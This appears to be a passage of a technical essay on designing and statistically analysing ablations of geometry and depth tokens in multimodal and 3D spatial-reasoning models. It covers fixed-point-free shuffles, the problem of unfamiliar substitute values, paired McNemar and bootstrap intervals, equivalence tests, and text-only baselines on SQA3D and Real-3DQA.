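Shuffling and swapping use real values, so they avoid most problems of scale. But a random permutation leaves one item in place on average, however many items there are, because each of n items has a 1/n chance of staying where it was. This is negligible with 576 tokens, but with four views it leaves an average of a quarter of the geometry unchanged.

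Of the 24 possible orders of four poses, only 9 move every pose. Another 8 leave one pose in place, 6 leave two, and 1 leaves all four. With two views, half of all random shuffles change nothing. A small drop in performance after a random shuffle may therefore mean that much of the geometry was still correct.

The remedy is to use only permutations without fixed points, as Li and colleagues did for camera poses. They left the images in order, moved every pose to a different image, and rebuilt the model's input with the usual software. That software expresses each pose relative to the first view, so it also recomputed the reference frame.

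Even a permutation without fixed points can leave the relative poses unchanged if the cameras are arranged symmetrically. Suppose four cameras stand a quarter turn apart on a circle, all facing the centre, and the images follow the order of the circle. If each image receives the pose of the next camera, the second pose is still a quarter turn from the first and the third is still a half turn away, so the model's input does not change. Three of the nine permutations without fixed points are rotations like this one. An experimenter who shuffles poses should therefore check that the relative poses have changed.

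Swapping geometry between examples has a similar weakness. Two kitchens may both have the fridge to the left of the table, so the wrong kitchen's geometry would still support the right answer. The example that supplies the geometry should come from a different scene and have a different correct answer. It should also have the same number of views and tokens as the original, or the swap changes more than the geometry.

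### Harm from unfamiliar values

A substitute can also hurt a model's performance simply by being unfamiliar. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies this problem in simpler models by examining how Breiman's permutation measure behaves when inputs are correlated. In its example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy status. Permuting pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, although its training data contains no pregnant men.

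In their simplest simulation, an outcome equals x₁ plus a little noise. A second input, x₂, is strongly correlated with x₁ but has no effect on the outcome. They trained random forests on 200 points, and in nearly every point the two inputs were both high, both low or both in between. Permuting x₂ creates points with a high x₁ and a low x₂. There are no training points nearby, so each tree returns the average of whichever distant points its branches group with the new one. In many trees those are points where both inputs are low, so the prediction is far too low. The error rises, and x₂ looks important although the outcome doesn't depend on it.

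A larger simulation with ten inputs gave the same kind of error. Random forests and neural networks both ranked two correlated inputs above three independent ones with exactly the same true effect. Linear models ranked them correctly. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that permuting input j raises the total squared error on average by

2βⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²,

where βⱼ is the input's coefficient and x̄ⱼ its mean. Correlation with other inputs doesn't appear in the formula, and an input with a coefficient of zero gets an importance of zero. The misleading results come from flexible models, which behave unpredictably away from their training data, and multimodal transformers are very flexible.

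One remedy is to draw the new values only from those that are plausible given the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) takes a related approach, restricting permutations to reduce extrapolation, and reports that the restricted measures are much better at identifying the variables that matter. In the linear case, plausible replacement values change the result to

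2βⱼ² Σᵢ var(xᵢⱼ | the other inputs).

This remedy fails for geometry that a model computes from its own images. A reconstruction model always produces the same depth map from the same images, so the variance in the formula is zero. Only that depth map is fully consistent with the images, so any substitute that changes the geometry will contradict them.

The other main remedy that Hooker and Mentch recommend is to retrain the model without the variable, which takes a lot of compute for a multimodal model. Comparing several substitutes takes less. Zeros, noise and a constant all contain no information about the scene, so if accuracy differs between them, lost information can't explain the difference. The least harmful substitute also limits how much of any drop lost information can explain. If a model scores 80% with its own depth tokens and 78% with noise, losing the information in those tokens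 lowers accuracy by at most two points. Any further drop under zeros must have another cause.

### The Token Replacement Test

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the model name which of several labelled points in an image is closest to the camera, a question that can be answered from a depth map. Their test set, HardBLINK, has 372 images, of which 124 have three points, 124 have four and 124 have five. Guessing would score (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/3, or 26.1%.

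Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 19,279 images to produce a block of depth tokens before answering. In the continuous version, a frozen image encoder and a small projector turn a depth map into vectors for the language model. For each model, they tried twelve combinations of encoder and vector count and tested the most accurate one, which had 64 vectors for LLaVA and 4 for Qwen. In the discrete version, the depth map becomes 100 entries from a fixed codebook, which the model writes as if they were words.

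The experiment overwrote the depth tokens at test time and kept the image, question, number of tokens and decoding procedure the same. A control reinserted the model's own tokens unchanged, to check that the replacement code did no harm by itself. The true depth came from measurements where they existed and otherwise from a fixed depth estimator.

| Accuracy on HardBLINK (%) | LLaVA, continuous | Qwen, continuous | LLaVA, discrete | Qwen, discrete |
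|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own depth tokens | 74.46 | 68.55 | 77.69 | 71.24 |
| Noise | 72.58 | 67.20 | 68.82 | 51.34 |
| First token repeated | 74.46 | 68.01 | – | – |
| Constant token | – | – | 73.66 | 58.87 |
| True depth | 74.73 | 67.74 | 78.76 | 80.64 |
| Separate model trained without depth tokens | 76.68 | 58.87 | 76.68 | 58.87 |

Replacing the continuous tokens barely changed the scores. With noise, LLaVA got seven fewer answers right out of 372 and Qwen five fewer, or 4% and 3% of their headroom. With true depth, LLaVA got one more right and Qwen three fewer. Differences this small mean little. When the Qwen test was run a second time, noise lowered the score by two answers. Switching off the cache that saves a model from recomputing earlier tokens, which shouldn't affect the answers in exact arithmetic, raised the score with the model's own tokens by four.

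According to the paper's introduction, zeros also do little harm to continuous tokens. But the results for these two depth models don't include zeros, and zeros did a lot of harm in two of the other models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The discrete tokens serve as a positive control because they show that these questions can reveal dependence on depth. In Qwen, noise lowered accuracy by 19.90 points, or 44% of the headroom. Constant tokens lowered it to 58.87%, exactly the score of the Qwen model trained without depth tokens, so they removed the whole advantage of training with depth tokens. Accuracy with noise was 7.53 points lower still. Random codebook entries are familiar tokens that together describe a nonsensical surface, and a model that follows them will make mistakes that it wouldn't make with no depth information.

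True depth raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.40 points, or 35 answers. This is the most convincing result in the experiment, because an unfamiliar input might easily make a model worse but is very unlikely to make it better at judging depth. As a control for the continuous version, it shows that the questions are suitable and that Qwen can learn to use depth tokens, but it does not show that overwriting four vectors is as thorough an intervention as overwriting 100 codebook entries.

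### Was there a gain to explain?

Continuous depth tokens did not improve LLaVA's score, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models keep most of their improvement when the content of continuous tokens is corrupted doesn't apply to it. Ordinary fine-tuning without depth tokens raised LLaVA from 32.00% to 76.68%. The continuous version scored 74.46%, and all twelve continuous combinations scored below 76.68%. The replacement results still show that the model doesn't depend on what the depth tokens contain, but they can't show that a gain came from the tokens' presence or position.

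The training details raise another doubt about LLaVA. For the reported continuous run, the appendix lists a weight of zero for the depth loss, the part of training that makes the predicted tokens resemble depth. The zero may be a mistake, because the appendix also lists a separate run without depth loss, with a different score. If the zero is correct, nothing trained LLaVA's own tokens to represent depth, so we should not expect replacing them with noise to matter. In that case the true-depth result is more informative, because LLaVA received true depth vectors during training and could have learned to use them.

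Qwen improved from 58.87% to 68.55% with depth tokens, and replacing those tokens with noise removed only 1.35 of the 9.68 points gained. But 68.55% was the best of twelve combinations tried on the same test images. Their average was 62.3%, and three scored below the model without depth tokens. The comparison model learned to give only a final answer, while the Qwen model with depth tokens learned to write out its reasoning first. Some of the gain that remained with noise may therefore come from the written reasoning, which replacing the depth tokens would not remove.

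The discrete version of LLaVA has the opposite pattern, which shows that a model can come to rely on an input that barely improves its accuracy. Its depth tokens raised accuracy by only one point over the model without them, but noise in those tokens lowered it by 8.87 points.

### When the substitute decides the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also applied the test to three models released by other groups. Before it answers, CoVT produces a short block of continuous tokens trained to reproduce the output of specialised vision models such as depth estimators. Mirage mixes latent visual tokens into its text. Mull-Tokens uses 20 latent tokens with no fixed meaning, so testing it reveals little about geometry in particular.

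| Accuracy (%) | CoVT, CV-Bench 2D | CoVT, CV-Bench 3D | Mirage, Spatial Planning | Mirage, HardBLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tokens | 76.26 | 80.83 | 76.25 | 26.08 |
| First token repeated | 76.26 | 80.83 | 75.75 | 26.61 |
| Plain noise | 21.39 | 19.00 | 74.75 | 18.82 |
| Noise matched to the model's own tokens | 74.65 | 79.17 | 76.25 | 22.85 |
| Zeros | 58.97 | 69.00 | 51.50 | 8.06 |
| True visual content | – | – | 75.00 | 25.00 |

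CoVT seems to depend almost completely on its depth tokens when they are replaced with plain noise, hardly at all when they are replaced with matched noise, and somewhere in between when they are replaced with zeros. None of these substitutes contains any information about the image. With matched noise, CoVT still scores 74.65% on CV-Bench 2D, so losing that information accounts for at most 1.61 of the 54.87 points that plain noise removed.

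The rest of that drop comes from damage done by the replacement itself. CV-Bench 3D questions have two options, so a model that had only lost its depth information could still score about 50% by guessing, but the score fell to 19%. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that CoVT relies more on the statistical distribution of its tokens than on their detailed content.

The results for repeating the first token are less informative than they look. With this substitute, CoVT's scores and all four Mull-Tokens scores match the intact scores to the second decimal. In both models, the replacement acts on the embeddings of placeholder tokens. If every placeholder in a block has the same embedding, copying the first one over the others changes nothing, so the scores would be identical whatever the model does with the tokens.

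Mull-Tokens' accuracy changed little with any substitute. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions on 700 questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 300 from SAT, a test of spatial reasoning. The largest drop was 1.43 percentage points on BLINK, or ten questions. In *Chain of Spatial Thoughts*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2026) found that their own model's accuracy changed just as little, but they argue that replacing input embeddings does not capture what later layers compute at those positions.

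Zhang and colleagues emphasise Mirage's fall on HardBLINK from 26.08% to 8.06% under zeros, which they take as a sign that the model is especially sensitive when it judges relative depth. But the zeros can't have removed an ability to judge depth, because Mirage had none on this test. Its 26.08% is 97 of the 372 questions, about what guessing would get, and it got only 93 right when given the true depth.

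The score of 8.06% is far enough below chance to suggest that zeros disrupted Mirage's replies, since Zhang and colleagues count an answer as wrong when their script can't find a label in it. On Spatial Planning, where Mirage performs well, zeros lowered the score by 24.75 points, more than on HardBLINK. Matched noise didn't lower it, so the loss of information can't have caused that drop either.

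### Combining substitutes

Li and colleagues ran a better-designed test on 3DThinker, a model that generates latent tokens before it answers. Its developers trained these tokens to match the features of a 3D reconstruction model. On 1,050 questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints, the version Li and colleagues tested scored 62.7% with the original tokens and 62.9% with zeros in their place. They then replaced each question's tokens with those the model had generated for another question, always one about a different scene and with a different correct option. Accuracy was 61.5%, or 12 fewer correct answers than with the original tokens.

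Zeros may be unfamiliar to the model, so a drop in performance would have been hard to interpret. Swapped tokens come from the model itself and look normal, but they describe the wrong scene, which should mislead any model that relies on them. Neither substitute made much difference, so the scale of the substitute can't be masking a dependence on the geometry. In the same study, GeoReader's accuracy did fall, from 89.2% to 77.2% without pose information and to 63.1% with shuffled poses, and every reply was still readable.

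Swapping is usually the best first test, because wrong geometry should hurt a model that uses geometry at least as much as missing geometry does. If accuracy falls, matched noise or a learned "missing" vector can show how much of the drop remains when the geometry is absent instead of wrong. If accuracy doesn't fall, supplying true geometry is the more useful next step, provided the model's own estimates are poor enough to leave room for improvement.

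## Measuring the change and its uncertainty

An ablation produces two lists of answers to the same questions, one from the intact model and one from the altered model. Most papers compute the accuracy of each list and subtract. This is correct, but you can't tell from two accuracies alone how much of the difference might be due to chance, or how many answers changed.

### Pairing the answers

The remedy is to compare the lists question by question. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that the model got right only before the ablation, and c the number that it got right only after. The change in accuracy is

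(c − b)/n.

To find its standard error, give each question a score of −1 if it belongs to b, +1 if it belongs to c, and 0 if the model was right both times or wrong both times. The mean score is the change in accuracy. The mean squared score is (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

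Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 77%, with b = 60 and c = 30. The standard error is 0.94 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a loss of 1.1. If the experimenter treats the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error is 1.84 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 0.6. The second interval is wider because it includes differences in difficulty between questions as noise, even though both runs used the same questions.

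*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by analysing the difference between their scores on each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled experiments, this pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can, especially if the experimenter also averages several sampled answers to each question. In a spatial reasoning example from *How and What to Imagine?* (2026), the separate 95% intervals for two training methods overlapped (35.5–39.9% and 38.1–42.4%), but a paired analysis of the same questions found a significant gap.

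Pairing requires no extra model calls, but the experimenter has to save each result with the question's identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual outcomes for each condition without linking them across conditions, so paired tests were not possible.

### Zeroed and shuffled poses in GeoReader

GeoReader gives a clear example of a large effect. Li and colleagues tested it on MindCube-Tiny, a benchmark of 1,050 questions about scenes photographed from two to four viewpoints. A typical question is what lies to the right of, or behind, a viewer at one of the camera positions. The answer often appears only in another photograph, so the model has to work out how the views fit together.

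The tested version is built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and receives the camera pose of each view. Software first converts the pose into 20 numbers for every image patch, including the direction of the line of sight through that patch and the camera's displacement from the first view. A small network, the Geometric Reader, condenses these numbers into one geometry token per view. The tokens follow the question in the input.

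A Reader trained only on the answers to spatial questions may produce tokens that the language model can't interpret. Li and colleagues therefore first train it on a task in which the language model receives images and geometry tokens and has to describe the camera's movement, for example as 0.4 metres to the right with a left turn of about 23 degrees. Training adjusts the Reader to make the correct distances, directions and angles more probable. It excludes the standard wording around them, which the model could predict without geometry. The language model stays frozen, so the Reader has to produce tokens that the model can already put into words.

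Each description covers only two views, the first and one other. When the model described all the views together, information about one view could be stored in another view's token. Training on pairs prevents this and raised the final accuracy from 77.8% to 89.2%.

In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze the Reader and train the language model on 10,000 MindCube questions. The token that enters the model for each view is

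B + g P(Z),

where Z is the Reader's output, P is a learned linear map, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the images and the question. B is the token's learned vector, which is all that the zeroing test leaves. In the shuffling test, the Reader computes Z from another view's pose.

| Geometry | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True poses | 937 | 89.2 | – |
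| Content zeroed | 811 | 77.2 | −12.0 |
| Poses shuffled across views | 663 | 63.1 | −26.1 |

Li and colleagues report these totals but not b and c. The totals still limit how uncertain the changes can be. The model got 113 questions wrong with true poses, so c can't exceed 113. For the zeroing test, b − c is 126, so b + c is between 126 and 352, and the 95% margin of error is between 2.0 and 3.4 points. For the shuffling test, the margin is between 2.7 and 3.9 points. Both losses are far too large to be chance, and so is the 14.1-point difference between them, which has a margin of error of at most 4.6 points.

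Wrong geometry did more harm than missing geometry because the model could still use it. With the content zeroed, GeoReader still has the photographs and the question, and objects that appear in several views often reveal where the cameras stood. Shuffled poses look like correct ones, so a model that relies on them will place the contents of a photograph in the wrong part of the scene and can choose a wrong option even when the images alone would have been enough. With shuffled poses, GeoReader was less accurate than a model that Li and colleagues trained on the same questions without geometry, which scored 68.6%.

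One of GeoReader's ordinary mistakes fits this explanation. The question stated that the second view was turned 90 degrees to the right of the first and the third view 180 degrees, and asked what lay to the right of someone facing the way the first camera faced. The poses were estimates from a reconstruction model, which put the turns at only 50 and 124 degrees and so made the third view the nearest to the right-hand direction. GeoReader named the table and chair in the third view instead of the window in the second, although the correct angles were in the question. A model following the estimated poses would give the same answer, but a single selected case can't prove that the pose error caused the mistake.

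### Tests, resampling and repeated shuffles

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results. If the ablation has no effect on accuracy, a question whose correctness changes is equally likely to move in either direction, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. For large counts, the experimenter computes

(b − c)²/(b + c)

and calls the change significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. GeoReader's zeroing result gives at least 45, whatever b and c were.

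The choice of test version matters when there are few changed questions. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the formula above with an exact coin-toss calculation and a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. They found the exact version too conservative and recommend mid-p as a compromise, since the formula sometimes gives slightly too many false positives. For b = 13 and c = 6, the p-values are 0.11 from the formula, 0.12 from mid-p and 0.17 from the exact calculation.

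A paired bootstrap also works for numerical questions with partial credit and for averages over several benchmarks, where b and c are not enough. The experimenter draws n questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's two results together, and recomputes the change. The experimenter repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed changes as the interval.

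The bootstrap can also allow for questions that are not independent. Several questions may concern the same room, and if the ablation causes the model to misjudge that room, it may get all of them wrong. The experimenter should then resample whole rooms rather than single questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases the same way, resampling each question together with all its rewordings. If questions come in groups of k and the changes within a group have a correlation of r, the true standard error is larger than the formula's by a factor of about √(1 + (k − 1)r). For groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 1.34. The margins of error calculated here from published totals assume independent questions, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

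Shuffling adds another source of variation, because a different shuffle might hurt performance more or less. Li and colleagues ran only one shuffle, with a fixed random seed. If their software drew a new permutation for each of the 1,050 questions, the standard error already includes most of this variation. If it applied the same permutation to every question with four views, the result depends on which permutation it drew.

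The experimenter can run several shuffles, average each question's correctness over them, and use the averages in the paired analysis. For camera poses, the experimenter can often run every shuffle. MindCube-Tiny has at most four views per question, so nine runs would cover every permutation that moves every pose.

### How much a null result rules out

The same study found almost no change in 3DThinker. *Think with 3D* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this model generates its own geometry. Before writing its reasoning, the model takes 12 steps in which its final-layer vector becomes the next input instead of a word. These 12 vectors are its latent tokens.

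The first training stage trains the model to reproduce written reasoning that ends in the right answer. A projector, which combines the latent tokens with image features, also has to match the features that VGGT, a 3D reconstruction model, computes from the same photographs. Matching those features doesn't require the answer to depend on the latent tokens. It may not even require the latent tokens to hold all of the geometry, since the projector also receives the image features.

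After its first training stage, 3DThinker scored 62.7% on MindCube-Tiny, compared with 53.4% for a model trained on written reasoning without latent tokens. Li and colleagues' tests suggest that the content of the latent tokens does not explain this difference. The model got 658 questions right with its own latent tokens, 660 with zeros and 646 with swapped tokens. These tests cover only the first-stage model, because Chen and colleagues have not released the weights of the final version, which scored 75.2% after reinforcement learning.

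McNemar's test would find no significant effect of zeroing here, but that alone doesn't show that zeroing has no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result can also arise when a real effect is too small to detect with the available data. With 50 questions, almost any ablation would appear harmless, so it is more useful to ask how large a loss the data can rule out.

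The margin of error for 3DThinker depends on b and c, the numbers of questions whose correctness changed in each direction, which Li and colleagues don't report. In principle, b could be 390 and c 392, which would give a margin of 5.2 points. It is more plausible that correctness changed on about 10% of the questions, which would give a margin of about 1.9 points. If it changed on only 2%, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

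The table below uses the same assumptions for the swapped latent tokens and for LLaVA's depth tokens. As the previous section described, replacing the depth tokens with noise lowered correct answers from 277 to 270 out of 372.

| Ablation | Assumed b, c | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DThinker, zeroed | 52, 54 | +0.2 | −1.7 to +2.1 |
| 3DThinker, zeroed | 10, 12 | +0.2 | −0.7 to +1.1 |
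| 3DThinker, swapped | 59, 47 | −1.1 | −3.1 to +0.8 |
| 3DThinker, swapped | 17, 5 | −1.1 | −2.0 to −0.3 |
| LLaVA, noise | 22, 15 | −1.9 | −5.1 to +1.3 |
| LLaVA, noise | 7, 0 | −1.9 | −3.3 to −0.5 |

Under either assumption, the zeroing result for 3DThinker rules out a loss of two points or more. The LLaVA result is much weaker. If correctness changed on 10% of its questions, the true loss could be as large as five points. Even in the last row, which assumes the fewest changes that could produce a difference of seven, the loss could be three points. The LLaVA experiment therefore found no measurable change, but it doesn't establish that there was none.

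The missing counts matter for the swapped results because a net loss of 12 correct answers could easily be due to chance if 106 questions changed correctness, but not if only 22 did. The published totals are consistent with no effect or a small one, but hardly with heavy reliance on the latent tokens. This agrees with the small attention weights that Li and colleagues measured between 3DThinker's answers and these tokens.

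The 3DThinker comparison also has a small mismatch. The 658 correct answers come from the developers' released outputs, but Li and colleagues generated the zeroed answers themselves. Software differences alone can change a few answers, and running the intact model through the new code would have shown how many.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can support the claim that an ablation made no important difference. The experimenter first sets a margin, the smallest change that would matter. In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, the experimenter checks whether the data rule out a loss or a gain as large as the margin, testing each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the measured change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between a loss and a gain of that size.

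If correctness changed on 10% of the questions, 3DThinker's zeroing result has a 90% interval from −1.4 to +1.8 points. It would pass with a margin of two points but fail with a margin of one. Under the same assumption, the LLaVA result would fail with any margin below 4.6 points.

The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises basing it on the smallest effect of interest. In a positional ablation, a natural basis is the improvement the developers attribute to the geometry. For 3DThinker that is about nine points, so passing with a two-point margin would rule out losing more than about a fifth of the improvement. A margin as large as the disputed effect is of little use. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested equivalence within five percentage points, which was also its threshold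 for a relevant effect, and it acknowledges that passing the test is compatible with an effect of that size.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to compressed models, committed in advance not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". It also points out that an equivalence claim comes with a sample-size requirement. If correctness changes on a share q of the questions and the true change in accuracy is zero, an 80% chance of passing with margin m takes roughly

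n = 8.6 q/m²

questions. With q = 0.10, that is about 340 questions for a margin of five points and about 2,140 for a margin of two. A benchmark of 372 questions can therefore support only a loose claim unless very few answers change.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean puzzles. McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models, but each difference was at most 4.8 points, within a ten-point margin. Similarly, if swapping the latent tokens changed the correctness of only 22 questions, the loss would be real but smaller than two points.

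### Changed answers behind equal accuracy

If accuracy passes an equivalence test, the geometry hardly improves the answers overall, but it can still change individual answers, because gains and losses can cancel. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about irrelevant text added to a prompt, which can change individual predictions while leaving overall accuracy almost the same.

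The share of changed answers measures this directly. It counts every question in b and c, plus those where the model moved from one wrong option to another. An intact model may also change some answers between runs, especially if it samples them at random, so the experimenter needs a baseline from repeated runs without an ablation. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.

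*S-Mind* (2026) reports changed answers and includes two suitable controls. Its model, also called S-Mind, stores the scene in a block of spatial tokens. The model repeats this block each time its written reasoning moves to a new viewpoint, and training makes the repeated tokens represent the scene from that viewpoint. After the model's reasoning stopped right after the last repeated block, the researchers replaced that block's internal states with those of the original block, which represents the scene before any change of viewpoint. They then let the model finish its answer.

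One control left the states unchanged and reproduced 99.71% of the original answers. The other added random vectors of the same length as the change the swap made.

| MindCube-Tiny questions | Accuracy: unchanged / swap / noise (%) | Answers changed: swap / noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (1,050) | 88.19 / 83.33 / 88.00 | 9.05 / 1.62 |
| Among (600) | 91.83 / 89.00 / 92.33 | 4.67 / 0.83 |
| Around (250) | 89.20 / 88.80 / 88.80 | 4.40 / 1.60 |
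| Rotation (200) | 76.00 / 59.50 / 74.00 | 28.00 / 4.00 |

On the "around" questions, the model got 222 right with both the swap and noise, so accuracy does not distinguish the two. However, the swap changed 11 answers and noise changed 4, and the bootstrap interval for the difference barely excludes zero. This is modest evidence that the model uses the transformed scene on these questions.

Publishing the share of changed answers also lets readers calculate an interval when b and c are missing, because b + c can't exceed the number of changed answers. The swap changed 95 answers and accuracy fell by 4.9 points, so the margin of error on that fall is at most about 1.8 points.

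### Averages over question types

The overall loss of 4.9 points in S-Mind hides large differences between question types. "Rotation" questions make up only 19% of the benchmark but account for 33 of the net loss of 51 correct answers. Their views barely overlap, so the photographs offer little help in reconstructing the scene when the spatial tokens are wrong. Without these questions, the loss would have been 2.1 points. On a benchmark with few questions of this type, the same model could appear to make almost no use of its geometry.

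GeoReader's results on six other benchmarks follow the same pattern. Li and colleagues compared it with a model they trained on the same data without geometry. They divided 23,019 questions by whether answering them requires metric geometry, such as distances, sizes or camera motion. GeoReader was 2.9 points more accurate on the 9,442 questions that require it and 0.3 points more accurate on the rest. The gain over all the questions is only about 1.4 points.

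Smaller categories show larger gains, but with much more uncertainty. GeoReader gained 13.5 points on camera motion in MMSI-Bench, which is ten more correct answers out of 74. If correctness changed on 20 of those questions, the margin of error is 11.4 points. The six benchmarks have 59 such categories, and about three would show a significant change at the 5% level by chance even if geometry made no difference. An experimenter who expects geometry to matter for particular question types should name them before running the ablation and make sure each has enough questions to detect the expected loss.

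## Checking that the questions require geometry: 3D scene models that answer without the scene

An ablation can only lower a model's score on questions whose answers depended on the missing input. For the question "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?", "TV" is usually right in any room, so scrambling the room's coordinates won't change the score even if the model can use them. The experimenter has to check that the questions require geometry before treating a null result as evidence about a model.

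Suppose a model can answer 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions from their wording alone. If scrambling the geometry lowers accuracy on the other 200 by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 4 points. Headroom measured from chance doesn't reveal this problem, because a model that sees only text may score far above chance. It is better to measure headroom from the blind baseline, which is the accuracy of a model that sees only the question, or the question with a blank scene.

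### Four controls

| Control | Procedure | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-trained model | Train a copy on questions and answers only | If it scores low: that this copy could learn to answer from the text | Whether the full model uses the scene |
| Blank scene | Give the finished model an empty scene or a grey image | If accuracy falls to chance: that this model was answering from the text alone | Whether the blank input itself did harm |
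| Mismatched scene | Give the finished model another example's scene | That a drop comes from an obviously artificial input | Cases where both scenes support the same answer |
| Filtering | Remove questions that a text-only model answers correctly | That those easy questions hide an effect | Whether the remaining questions need geometry or only a picture |

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why the first three controls measure different things. A model trained blind is separate from the model under test, so its score describes the dataset. Deleting an input from a finished model tests that model, but under conditions it wasn't trained on, so they prefer swapping in a mismatched one. They also checked by hand whether the swap should change the answer. On VQAv2, the model's original answer was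 wrong for the new photograph in 92% of the pairs they examined.

### A text-only model on SQA3D

SQA3D is a benchmark about scanned rooms. Each item describes where an observer is standing and asks a question such as what is on the observer's right. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 3D scene models on SQA3D's text alone, including LEO, a general-purpose model that takes in point clouds of the objects in a room.

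The blind version of LEO scored 50.6%, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary version. It beat two models that received the scene, 3D-LLM (49.6%) and Chat-3D v2 (48.1%). On ScanQA, a similar benchmark without an observer, blind LEO scored 33.0% and ordinary LEO 32.3%. These scores use refined exact match, which is less strict than plain exact match because it tolerates some differences in wording.

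Ma and colleagues also removed inputs from the finished LEO model at test time.

| Input to LEO on SQA3D | Exact match (%) | Refined match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 49.4 | 52.2 |
| 3D input shuffled | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| No 3D input | 32.4 | 43.3 |
| No description of the observer | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| No 3D input and no description | 18.6 | 30.1 |
| No question | 0.2 | 10.4 |

Without 3D input, LEO still gets 32.4% of the answers exactly right. Removing the input lowers its score by 17.0 points under exact match but only 8.9 under refined match, so nearly half of the exact-match loss comes from acceptable answers that were worded differently. The refined score of 43.3% still understates how well the questions can be answered from text alone, because the version trained without 3D input scored 50.6%. A blind baseline that only removes the scene at test time can therefore make a benchmark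 look more dependent on geometry than it is.

When LEO had the 3D input, removing the description of the observer lowered its score by only half a point. Questions about what lies to the observer's right should be impossible to answer without that description, unless the observer's position reaches the model some other way. Without 3D input, the description raised LEO's score by 13.2 points. It often names nearby objects, so it probably helped LEO predict what else was in the room.

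### From SQA3D to Real-3DQA

Ma and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, Real-3DQA, by filtering SQA3D. They removed a question if LEO, Chat-Scene or 3D-LLM answered it correctly both with 3D input and after text-only fine-tuning. They also removed questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from the text. This reduced the test set from 3,519 questions to 1,485. GPT-4o-mini accounted for only 112 of the removals and the comparison with text-only LEO for about 1,200, so prompting a general model without the scene would have missed most of the questions that a trained text-only model could answer.

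| Model | SQA3D, exact (%) | Real-3DQA, exact (%) | Relative fall, exact (%) | Relative fall, refined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-3D v2 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 92 | 80 |
| 3D-LLM | 47.8 | 7.5 | 84 | 79 |
| LEO | 49.4 | 14.3 | 71 | 63 |
| Chat-Scene | 54.4 | 17.0 | 69 | 61 |
| GPT4Scene | 60.6 | 33.1 | 45 | 42 |

The project page for *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026) describes these falls as "up to 92%" and concludes that linguistic shortcuts largely explain the original scores. The 92% is Chat-3D v2's relative fall in exact-match score.

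Part of the fall comes from the filter itself, because its LEO step removed only questions that LEO had answered correctly. Removing about 1,200 correct answers by itself lowers LEO's refined score from 52.2% to about 27%, regardless of how LEO arrived at those answers. LEO's final score was 19.1%. The same objection applies to Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM.

The filtering did not use Chat-3D v2 or GPT4Scene, so their drops in score are better evidence, but the filter also changes which answers are common. Suppose 100 questions ask whether a door is open or closed, and 60 of the doors are closed. A blind model learns to answer "closed". If the full model also gets those 60 right, the filter removes them and leaves the 40 open doors. A model that always answers "closed" would then drop from 60% to zero, and one that always answers "open" would rise from 40% to 100%, though neither uses the scene.

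The questions that remain need some information about the room, but not necessarily its geometry. Real-3DQA still asks about the colour and state of objects, which a photograph could show. GPT4Scene, the best model on the new benchmark, relies on an image-language model and has no explicit 3D encoder. Jin, He and Yang (*Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, 2025) tested ordinary image-language models on 3D benchmarks for comparison and argued for separating 3D abilities from those that need only text or images. An experimenter running a positional ablation should check which of the remaining questions a model can answer from images without the geometry channel.

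### Rotating the observer

Real-3DQA's second test rotates the observer in place. For 750 questions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the description of the observer for turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, kept the wording of the question, and updated the answer. Reviewers checked the results against the layout of the room. For example, if the whiteboard is on the observer's right, something else will be there after a half turn. If all four viewpoints have different answers, a model that always gives the most typical answer can be right for at most one of them.

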